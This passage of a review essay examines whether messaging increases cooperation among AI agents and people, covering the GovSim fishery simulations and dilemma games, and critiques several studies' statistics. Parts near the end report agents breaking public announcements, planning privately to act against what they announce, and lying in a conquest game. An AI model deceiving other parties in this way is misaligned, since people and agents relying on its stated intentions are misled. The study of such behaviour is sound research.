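| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The participants without messages attended a different university laboratory from those who chatted with the AI. This weakens the comparison a little, but a difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

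When they could talk, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with each other, though the difference was at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Earlier experiments, mostly without communication, found that people cooperate less with machines and feel less guilty about exploiting them. The silent condition here looks similar, since the AI nearly always opened by cooperating and participants often defected anyway. In 99.6% of the silent games where cooperation broke down, the person defected first.

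A 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, with the same payoffs but only human players, gave a different result on timing. Cooperation rose from 26% without messages to 79% with one conversation and 90% with repeated conversations. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need the later conversations to repair broken agreements, whereas an AI that starts cooperatively and rarely defects first leaves little to repair. But Dvorak and Fehrler's software misreported one action in ten, so players had accidental defections to explain to each other. That would make later conversations more useful whether the partner was a person or an AI.

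### Strategies and messages

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which of six strategies best fitted people's choices. Always defecting was the best fit for an estimated 40% of participants in the silent condition and almost none in the others. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Its estimated share was 40% against a person and zero against the AI, where the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally, also at 40%.

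Some of the apparently unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate. Tit-for-tat looks the same as unconditional cooperation until a partner defects, and only about 16% of rounds in the AI chat conditions came after any defection.

People wrote differently to each other than to the AI. Messages between people had a median length of two words, and 5.5% of them discussed payoffs, compared with 14% of people's messages to the AI under the same arrangement. When participants had only one conversation with the AI, 21% of their contributions set out a rule for the game, compared with 3% when they could talk every round. Participants with only one conversation had to use it to plan the whole game, while those who would talk again in a minute could leave the plan unstated.

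The paper reports that players followed conditional promises, such as cooperating for as long as the partner does, in 94% to 98% of cases. They carried out threats to punish in only 50% of the 108 cases where the partner had defected. These figures pool the messages of both players, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of the promises and threats, so they are mainly evidence about whether a language model's actions match its messages. By the paper's own percentages, people made only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises in the single-conversation condition. In the condition with repeated chat, people made about 14 threats in total, so at least 94 of the 108 tested threats came from the AI.

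### Which explanations could apply to models

This explanation should also apply to agents in coordination games, because knowing what others intend can affect any player that uses the information. Better understanding could help agents too, since one that has misjudged the rules or failed to work out a sustainable catch might learn from a message that explains it. A strong model may gain little in this way from a simple two-choice game.

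It is harder to tell how commitment applies to models. In people it seems to rest on feeling bound, but these experiments can be explained without assuming that a model feels anything. A model could behave as if bound because its training favours honesty, or because its earlier promise is still in its context and it tends to stay consistent with what it has written. GPT-5.2's record of promises fits either explanation. That game was also a fairly easy test of commitment, because cooperation was profitable and the model gave up much less by keeping a promise than it would have in a single round.

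Norms might carry over to models in a similar form, because models learn from text in which people make agreements and condemn those who break them. Guilt, the effects of seeing a face, and group identity, in the sense of actually caring about a group one has joined, depend most clearly on being human, though a model might still imitate the behaviour that goes with them. Repeating the 1977 unrelated-conversation test with agents would be easy, and would help show whether friendly text alone is enough to increase cooperation or whether the agents have to discuss the dilemma.

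The experiment with GPT-5.2 can't show whether communication makes a model more cooperative. Without any messages, the AI already cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, so a channel could hardly increase its first-round cooperation. Nearly all of the measured change was in the people's behavior.

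## Commons simulations with and without talk

To find out whether talk changes what models do, researchers need to compare groups of agents that have a communication channel with groups that don't, with no humans in either. Piatti and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which several later studies have reused.

### How the lake works

Five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, a moderator announces what each one took, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish never recover and the run ends. Otherwise the run lasts twelve months. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own income in the long run.

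If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely. If each catches 12, the stock falls from 100 to 40 and recovers only to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. Each ends up with 32 tons on average, compared with 120 for a full year at 10 tons a month. Even a catch of 11 tons each empties the lake in the fourth month.

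An agent can still gain by taking more than its share if the others hold back. When four agents catch 9 tons each and the fifth catches 14, the total is 50 and the lake refills completely.

In two other scenarios with the same numbers, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. Agents generally did worse in these. Piatti and colleagues suggest this may be because agents have to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one.

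Most models emptied the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 53% of runs. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but comparing talking and silent groups of the same model can still be informative.

### Removing the discussion

To test the effect of removing communication, Piatti and colleagues used the four models that had lasted the full year in more than 10% of runs. Averaged over these models and the three scenarios, about 24% of harvesting decisions exceeded the sustainable threshold with discussion and about 45% without it. Piatti and colleagues report the increase in overuse as 22 percentage points, although their introduction gives 21.

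The over-usage measure counts individual decisions rather than tons of fish. When one agent catches 14 tons and four catch 9 each, one decision in five counts as over-usage, even though the lake refills. Silent groups of GPT-4o agents overused the lake in nearly a third of their decisions, yet they lasted all twelve months in every run. These groups didn't need discussion to sustain the lake, but discussion may have led the agents to share the catch more evenly. Across all the runs, silent groups divided the resource slightly less equally than groups that talked.

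Talk looks much less beneficial when measured by survival time. The table shows the average number of months each group lasted, first with discussion and then without it.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

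Groups that talked lasted longer than groups that didn't in five of the twelve cases, shorter in five, and equally long in two, where both reached the maximum. On average, groups that talked lasted about one month longer, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109). They also collected slightly more of the resource, though that difference is even less certain.

On average, silent groups lasted about a month longer than talking ones in the fishery, while talking groups lasted about two months longer in the pasture and the river. Talk may help more where the problem is harder to understand, but this is only a guess because there were around five runs per case.

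### Three problems with the comparison

Removing the discussion may also have removed information. The moderator announces individual catches at the start of the meeting, and Piatti and colleagues do not state whether silent agents still received this announcement. Without it, an agent could infer the others' catches only from the stock. A stock of 80 tons at the start of the second month means that the group took 60, but a stock of 100 means only that it took 50 or less, and in neither case could an agent tell who took too much. GovSim has a setting that hides individual catches while leaving the conversation on, so researchers could separate the two effects by running all four combinations of conversation on or off and catches shown or hidden.

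Agents that cannot talk also miss a planning step. After each meeting, the program has every agent write down anything from the conversation it should remember for its plans, and later prompts can include these notes. Some of the benefit of talk could come from this extra request to plan.

The third problem is in the over-usage scores. A run that ends in the first month contains five harvesting decisions, so its score should be a multiple of 20%. But Claude-3 Haiku's five fishery runs, which all included discussion and ended within a month, each scored 35.71%, or 5 ÷ 14. Other models' one-month runs scored two, three or four fourteenths. Haiku's agents split the 100 tons almost equally, so each took about 20 tons. That is twice the sustainable amount, so the score should have been 100%.

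The silent scores don't have this problem. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o scored 11.33% and 31.67% in the silent fishery, which match 34 and 95 of the 300 decisions in five full runs. The most likely explanation is that the total for talking groups included other logged steps, such as conversation turns. This would make over-usage look lower with talk than it was.

It is hard to know how much of the 22-point gap would remain after a correction. Multiplying by 14 ÷ 5 raises GPT-4o's fishery score with talk from 0.35% to about 1%, still far below its score without talk. The same correction raises Claude-3 Opus from 19% to 53%, above its score of 39% without talk. The factor can't be the same for every model, because it would put Qwen-110B's pasture score above 100%. The 22 points are therefore best treated as an upper estimate. Survival time is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on counting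 decisions.

### What the agents talked about

Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify the agents' statements by type. Negotiation makes up 62% of the dialogue according to their introduction, but 54% according to their main analysis. The detailed results by model and scenario average 62%, so the 54% is probably a mistake. The classification is rough, since a human checker agreed with the model's more detailed labels only 72% of the time.

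In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable level. Some agents were too cautious. In one conversation, agents who had caught 49 tons considered a joint limit of 40, which would leave 60 tons to double to 120, 20 more than the lake can hold. GPT-4o groups that could talk never let the fishery collapse, but they collected only 59% of the possible catch.

Discussion can help a group that hasn't worked out a safe catch, because an agent that calculates it correctly can tell the others. The models of 2024 needed this help. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose an amount on its own, none averaged more than about 30% sustainable choices.

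Telling the agents the sustainable limit worked better than letting them talk. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if all took the same amount. Averaged over a wider range of models, this lengthened survival by four months. Qwen-110B, which had gained almost nothing from discussion, lasted the full year in every run of all three scenarios. These agents could still talk, so the sentence may have worked partly by giving them a number to agree on.

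Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group could keep its agreement when a newcomer joined after three months. They instructed the newcomer to care only about making money, even if the fish ran out. The share of GPT-4o runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer made a large first catch and then cut back after the others discussed it. They didn't run this test without discussion, so the newcomer could also have cut back because fish stocks were falling.

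### Later runs of the simulation

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment with three runs per condition. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery and that smaller ones failed without the extra sentence. They did not repeat the comparison between agents that could talk and agents that could not, so their results support the simulation's general findings but not the claim about communication.

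They also put DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same group, and report that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. Conversation is an obvious explanation, but a weak model could also have copied the catches the moderator announced.

More recent models still have trouble even when they can talk. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. Five agents need 35 tons a month, well below the 50 that the full lake can replace. With ordinary discussion, 72.5% of runs lasted all twelve rounds, but only 52.5% did so without any agent starving.

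Rehm then let agents pass binding laws, which the program enforced. The share of runs that lasted without starvation rose to 75%, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a harder version, the lake's capacity fell to 65 tons, and there was just enough fish for everyone over the whole run if the group saved early. Only 5% of groups managed this, with or without laws. Every group in both versions could talk, so these results can't measure the effect of talk, but they show that being able to talk is far from enough.

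### What silent agents manage

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without messages, playing 50 games in each scenario with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Ordinary agents had an average survival score of 26.5%. The score appears to be the share of the twelve months that the resource lasted, since the lowest score, 8.3%, is one-twelfth and belongs to groups that took the whole stock at once. If so, the ordinary agents' resource lasted 3.2 months on average across the three scenarios and 5.6 months in the fishery.

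Asking agents to predict each other's actions before choosing raised the score to 46.5% with one method but lowered it to 16.4%, or about two months, with another. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake has a reason to fish first, even if its prediction is accurate.

Yuan and colleagues got much better results with different instructions. They told each agent to work out whether the situation requires everyone to do the same thing, divide the work, or take turns, and whether somebody has already divided the work. With a shared stock, the sensible answer is to take separate shares, and five copies of a model can each reach this answer alone. The survival score rose to 85.2%, or just over ten months, without any messages.

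This experiment is also relevant to the missing announcement in the 2024 comparison. When Yuan and colleagues hid the other agents' past harvests, the score under their method fell only to 81.5%, not a significant drop. But their method directs agents to focus on the shared situation instead of each other, so losing this information might affect ordinary agents more.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 act as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. They can store energy privately, reduce their demand, or give to and draw from a shared reserve. They can't communicate or see what the others contributed or withdrew.

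The reserve refills fastest at about half its capacity. A hypothetical reserve with a capacity of 100 units might regain 10 units a round when it holds 50, but only 6.4 when it holds 20. A group that keeps drawing 10 units a round after the reserve falls below half will therefore drain it faster and faster.

All three models preserved the reserve when the group's remaining need was no more than the reserve's maximum regrowth in a round. When the need was 10% or 20% higher, all of them overdrew it. At 20%, the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, leaving the agents with less energy later in the run. Success in the easy conditions isn't much evidence of restraint, since agents could take what they needed without harming anyone, and only the hard conditions required someone to use less.

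Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested players would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future. The agents behaved as if they gave later rounds too little weight. The study did not test agents that could talk to each other, but messages might help with this kind of failure by letting agents warn each other about future consequences and agree on who should cut back.

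### When copies all choose alike

Groups often consist of several copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. In the lake simulation, the copies do fine if each catches 10 tons, but they empty the lake in the first month if each catches 20. A mixed group might include a cautious agent whose small catch partly offsets the others'.

In other problems, agents fail when they make the same choice. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. In one version a target counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in the other only if both did. Ordinary agents completed 97% of the games in which they had to choose the same target but only 41% of those in which they had to choose different ones.

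A short calculation shows why changing the prompt or adding randomness can't fully solve this. Suppose both agents choose independently, with the same probabilities. With eight balls left, the chance that they pick the same one is at least 1/8, and it is that low only if every ball is equally likely. They therefore separate with a probability of at most 7/8. If they succeed, six balls remain, then four, then two:

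chance of never colliding ≤ 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

To do better, the agents need something that makes their choices differ, such as a rule that one starts from the top of the list and the other from the bottom. When Yuan and colleagues removed randomness, labeling one agent the leader and the other the follower was not enough, and the pair never finished a game that required different choices.

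Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found the same failure in much newer models. Each agent has one job to run on one of two servers, and the agents can't exchange messages. In the main test, nine jobs remain with one round left. The large server can run six jobs and the small one two, so the group can finish eight if at least six agents choose the large server and at least two choose the small one.

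The agents receive a record showing that the large server has just recovered from a fault. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol then sent nearly every request to the large server, left the small one idle and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many requests to the small server and finished 4.9 jobs.

Selfishness doesn't explain this. If the other eight agents all choose the large server, the ninth agent's job has a 6 in 9 chance of running there and is certain to run on the small server. The problem also wasn't only that the agents didn't know how many others were competing. When Ezaki and colleagues told Haiku that nine agents remained, every copy still chose the large server.

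A meaningless difference between the agents helped two of the models. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, Sol's average rose from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When every agent in a group had the same number, Sol finished 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5. Both versions used the same numbers equally often, so the gain came from the differences within a group. Haiku did not use the numbers, and Luna barely did.

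This limits how much shared information can help. In another test, all the agents read a report of how many requests each server had received. All sixteen first chose the large server. The ten whose requests were rejected then all moved to the small one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. A message that gives every copy the same fact could have the same effect. In conversation, however, agents can assign each other different tasks by name. GovSim's agents also speak one at a time, so the first can make a proposal before the others reply. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ezaki and colleagues tested whether assigning tasks and taking turns would be enough to keep agents from all moving together.

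### A game with announcements and lies

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested a newer model with and without messages, but in a much more hostile setting. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini build industry and military forces, and can attack neighbours to seize their industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared natural stock, as do any military forces that an agent's green industry doesn't offset. If the stock runs out within 40 turns, everyone loses. The instructions falsely say that agents can restore the stock, when they can only slow its decline.

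In the version with messages, agents tell their neighbours whether they plan to attack next turn, and whom. The stock ran out in 40% of runs without these announcements and in 7% of runs with them. But agents attacked slightly more often with announcements, and the share that survived fell from 65% to 35%, so the large drop in exhausted stocks doesn't mean that they learned to cooperate. The stock may have lasted longer partly because fewer agents were left to use it.

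The 7% also combines four conditions, and in two of them agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been. No run with these records exhausted the stock. Among runs with announcements but no such records, 13% did, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 40% of silent runs that did.

Even when agents hadn't been told they could lie, 44% of their announcements didn't match what they did next. Permission to lie raised this to 65%. Most of the mismatches were threats that an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Bhandary and colleagues count all of these as lies, but some may have been changes of plan, since the agents' situation could change before the next turn. In at most 2% of announcements, an agent promised peace and then attacked.

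The 44% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents would lie about fishing, because a false promise to limit a catch is more like a broken promise of peace than a bluff. More agents survived and more of the stock remained when agents were allowed to lie, so messages can accompany a better-preserved resource even when many of them are unreliable. A channel may therefore preserve a resource without making its users honest or peaceful.

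### How much talk helps

The best estimate from these experiments is that free discussion about a shared resource adds about one month in twelve, but the true effect could be zero. The experiments used models from 2024, and the direction of the effect varied between models and scenarios. The larger effect in the game with attacks comes from announcements about fighting, so it is weak evidence of whether agents can agree to use less.

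Current models may gain less from having a safe catch explained to them, because they are better at arithmetic than earlier models. They could still need a channel to divide a limited amount among themselves. They would need it most when there isn't enough for everyone, but that is when Rehm's talking agents nearly always failed.

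## Two-player and small-group games: does talk change choices, and are promises kept?

In the lake simulations, agents have to limit their fishing, calculate a safe catch and divide it, so it is hard to tell which of these tasks talking helped with. Games with two to five players and a few possible moves are less realistic but easier to interpret. Researchers can run thousands of them and compare what each agent announced with what it did.

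### What agents do in silence

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four dilemmas once each, without messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, and Gemini did so with or without step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often cooperated. It did so about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth, a public goods game.

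In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that did not communicate contributed half their tokens. That game had several rounds, which probably explains much of the difference.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make it in a player's interest to cooperate. In the first, the same players meet repeatedly. In the second, players change partners but can see each partner's record. The third lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows, and the fourth lets them sign contracts that attach payments to particular actions. The agents themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them.

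The contracts and mediators are binding, unlike cheap talk. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires any defector to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

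A mediator can achieve the same thing by cooperating for both players if both delegate their decisions to it. If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so the other player can't exploit them.

| Arrangement | Average payoff (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 |
| New partners, with their full history | 0.23 |
| New partners, with their own past actions | 0.32 |
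| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Cheap talk isn't among the mechanisms, so the study can't rank it against them. But repetition alone recovers more than half of the possible gain, so a study of talk in a repeated game has to show that talk adds to what repetition already provides.

### More cooperation and steadier behaviour

Lorè and colleagues compared talk with silence on a much larger scale than the lake studies. They used four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four games in which two players choose A or B for ten rounds. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the third, Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of the partner's move. In the fourth, Harmony, A always earns more than B, with 5 points instead of 1 if the partner chooses A, and 3 instead of 0 if the partner chooses B.

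Each game had six versions, one described neutrally and the others as a business, environmental, social, team or international matter. Every combination, with and without messages, had 100 pairs of agents, for a total of 19,200 games.

The main measure was how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next, which is different from how often it cooperated. An agent that defects every round never changes its choice, while one that alternates between cooperating and defecting changes it every round but cooperates half the time. Some changes are also sensible, such as retaliating after a partner defects.

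Agents changed their choice 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent that chose at random with fixed odds would change at most half the time, so the agents without messages switched more systematically than that. Most copies of Qwen and Granite alternated for all ten rounds, even in Harmony. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend to avoid repeating the letter they last wrote, but they did not test this.

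This matters for the results on cooperation. The table compares silence with talk, in that order.

| Model | Changes of choice, prisoner's dilemma | Choices of A, prisoner's dilemma | Choices of A, Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% / 13% | 44% / 91% | 50% / 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% / 24% | 48% / 76% | 53% / 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% / 22% | 72% / 82% | 93% / 94% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% / 36% | 70% / 80% | 86% / 86% |

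Averaged over the four models, talk raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82%, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 42% to 72%. But talk also raised the share of A choices in the Harmony game by 19 percentage points. Players in Harmony have no selfish reason to choose B, so a greater willingness to cooperate can't explain that increase. For Qwen and Granite, much of the apparent gain in cooperation may have come from talk stopping them from alternating between A and B.

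The results for Gemma and Falcon are more informative because these models alternated much less. Talk barely changed their play in Harmony but raised their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 9 to 11 points. About 10 points is therefore a more reasonable estimate of how much talk raised cooperation, at least in small models. Part of that increase may be due to the longer instructions that talking agents received.

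The stag hunt results fit the theory fairly well. Agents need only modest confidence in their partner to choose A, and Gemma and Falcon already chose it in 91% and 87% of rounds without messages. That left little doubt for messages to remove, and allowing them changed these rates by less than 2 percentage points.

Talk reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, made no clear difference in 20, and increased switching in five. All five involved Gemma or Falcon in games described as social or team interactions.

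*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma alone, also found steadier play with one-sentence messages. It measured how smoothly the group's average cooperation changed over the ten rounds. That measure can miss alternation, because if half the agents start with A, half start with B, and all alternate, the average stays at 50%. The later study avoids this problem by following each agent separately.

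### What in a message has the effect

Any extra text might change a model's next choice, regardless of its content. To test this, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from recorded games and changed only the text just before the agent's choice. They then used the model's probabilities to calculate how often it would be expected to change its choice between rounds.

For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message. Irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the sky, reduced it by 7 points, but increased it by 8 points when presented as a message from the partner. Qwen's response thus depended on both the content and the apparent sender.

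The other models give much weaker evidence that content matters. Falcon became about as steady after irrelevant facts as after a real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest real message made almost no difference. But Granite had become far steadier in the full games, so something other than the latest message must have caused the change, perhaps earlier messages, the history the agents had built up or the instructions.

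Another result complicates the explanation even for Qwen. When the replay presented an agent's own message as its partner's, switching fell by 13 points, the same drop as with the partner's real message. The agent apparently didn't need to learn anything new about its partner to switch less. However, both agents were copies of the same model and probably wrote similar messages, so the swap may not have removed much information.

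Lorè and colleagues also varied the partner's last move and gave the agent either a standard cooperative message about mutual benefit or a standard selfish one about the sender's own score. If the partner had just chosen A, the selfish message increased Gemma's expected switching by 12 points compared with the cooperative one. If the partner had just chosen B, it reduced switching by 24 points. Granite showed the same pattern. Both models switched less when the message matched the sender's last move, which suggests that a message's effect depended on what the sender had just done.

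In a final test on Qwen and Falcon, the researchers removed a component of the models' internal activity that distinguishes the two kinds of message. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of switching from 6% to 70%. They didn't test removing a random component of the same size, which might have had a similar effect.

These controls measure steadiness, but they don't show whether the content of a message, rather than its presence, made agents more cooperative. The prompt also ruled out explicit promises, so the experiment can't show what effect they would have.

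### Public messages in a game that ends with an attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used larger models and allowed them to state their plans. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as the selfish choice. The agents don't know how many periods there will be.

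Without messages, 52 of 80 games (65%) ended in an attack. With a public log of messages, 34 of 80 did (42.5%). Attacks fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5, while Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked with or without messages.

However, the reduction came almost entirely from games in which both agents attacked, which fell from 27 to 7. Games in which one agent attacked a peaceful partner rose slightly, from 25 to 27. The channel therefore made agents less aggressive overall, but it did not make an agent less likely to be exploited by its partner.

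The timing suggests that the messages themselves did little. Agents could not read each other's messages until after period 1, but 51 of the 52 first attacks in the silent games, and 33 of the 34 in the games with messages, came in that period. The whole difference therefore arose before any agent could have read a message. The most likely explanation is that having a channel changed the agents' first move, either because they were told about a public log or because they were asked to write something for others to see.

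Some messages were serious attempts to cooperate. GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one round ahead, so that nobody would fear a surprise attack. But nearly half of GPT-5's messages argued openly for attacking. In one game, an agent proposed cooperating, while another stated that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing, and attacked. If this was the first period, the second agent had not yet seen the proposal. Its announcement was honest, but it used the argument for defecting in a one-round game, even though this game could continue.

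Chupilkin also ran silent games in which agents knew there would be exactly ten periods. All 80 ended in an attack, including all of Sonnet's, and 60 ended in the first period. This is what the theory predicts. Adding messages to this version would be a harder test, because messages should make no difference there.

### Breaking a promise that somebody else wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tests whether agents do what they announced in games played once, using nine models and six games with groups of three to five. Each prompt told the model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. The models didn't write these announcements. The prompts covered every combination of announcements, so all the models faced the same temptations.

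On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they appear. In the public goods game, for example, the announced contribution could be any whole number from 0 to 5. A model that ignored the announcement and always contributed nothing would break five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-235B all broke 83% of theirs in that game.

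Breaking an announcement can also help the other players. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others share the cost. In groups of three, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each broke half of their announcements. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish and DeepSeek always ordered the cheap one, whatever they had announced.

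The study classifies each broken announcement by its effect on the agent and on the group. Agents broke their announcements in 73% of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, and in 38% of the cases where they could gain only by hurting it. They also gave up points to help the group in 28% of the cases where this was possible. The models were thus more willing to break an announcement for their own gain when the group didn't lose by it, although the kinds of opportunity also differ between games.

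A second model read the agents' explanations and found that most didn't acknowledge the broken announcement. This is only weak evidence that the agents overlooked it, since the prompt asked for brief reasoning. A more basic problem is that a researcher made up the announcement, so it may not trigger commitment if commitment in models works through consistency with their own earlier text. The study shows that models often break a past announcement described in the prompt, but they might be more likely to keep a promise they wrote themselves.

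### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its intended action, and then chose its action after reading all the announcements. An agent could therefore act differently from its announcement because it had planned to or because it changed its mind.

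The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of a single model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must give up a reward or all suffer | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Bar: going is worthwhile only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
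| Fishing: the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Every model's rate depended heavily on the game. Llama's varied most, from 10% to 98.6%. Shi and colleagues describe a range from 0% to 98.6% for the same model, but their detailed results show that the 0% is Claude's.

Across all these groups, agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and roughly four-fifths of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma was one exception. Fewer than one in twenty of its broken announcements differed from its private plan, so it mostly changed its choice after receiving the others' announcements.

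The prompts may have encouraged planned deception. They asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. They later emphasized that its actual choice was private. An agent that had to make only an announcement and a choice might deceive less often.

More honest agents were also not always more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points. Llama agents did the reverse and earned almost 3. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and kept most of them afterwards, but their earnings stayed at 2 because they still ordered the expensive dish and now announced it.

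Over ten rounds of the public goods game, the share of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5% among GPT-5.2 agents and from 100% to 8% among Claude agents. By the end, the GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing, while the Claude agents, judging by their average earnings, contributed about 2 of their 5 tokens. A falling rate of deception therefore shows that messages have become more reliable, but not that the group is cooperating.

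### When keeping a promise pays

According to the theory, agents should keep promises when it is in their interest. The weakest-link game is the clearest case. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If everyone else chooses 5, a player earns 5 points by matching them and fewer by choosing less. A player who plans to make little effort gains nothing when the others work harder, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply.

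Claude agents always did what they announced and earned the maximum of 5 points in every round. GPT-5.2 and Llama also broke relatively few announcements in this game, and both broke them far less often after the first round, but they averaged only 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. The game was not run without announcements, so it's unclear how much they helped Claude, which might have chosen 5 anyway.

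The fishing game fits less well. If five agents agree to catch 3 fish each, the total is exactly 15, and an agent that takes a fourth fish makes the lake collapse and gets nothing, so no agent should gain by breaking the agreement. Yet GPT-5.2 agents broke 74% of their announcements and Claude agents 54%, and both earned little more than 1 point a round. Llama agents kept 90% of theirs and earned about 2. An agent may be tempted to announce a small catch and take a large one if it expects others to leave some fish unclaimed, but when several agents do this at once, they all lose.

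Announcements can even hurt coordination when agents need to do different things. In the bar game, two of the five agents can go and earn 10 points each, while the others stay home and earn nothing. Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, so they all earned almost nothing. Staying home is sensible if everybody says they are going, but the group would have earned more if two agents had kept their word.

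### Groups that mix models

A message can fail to help because the speaker doesn't keep to it or because the listener doesn't believe it. Copies of one model may tend to write and interpret messages in the same way, but in a mixed group, an agent that keeps its promises may meet others that don't, or may find that nobody trusts it.

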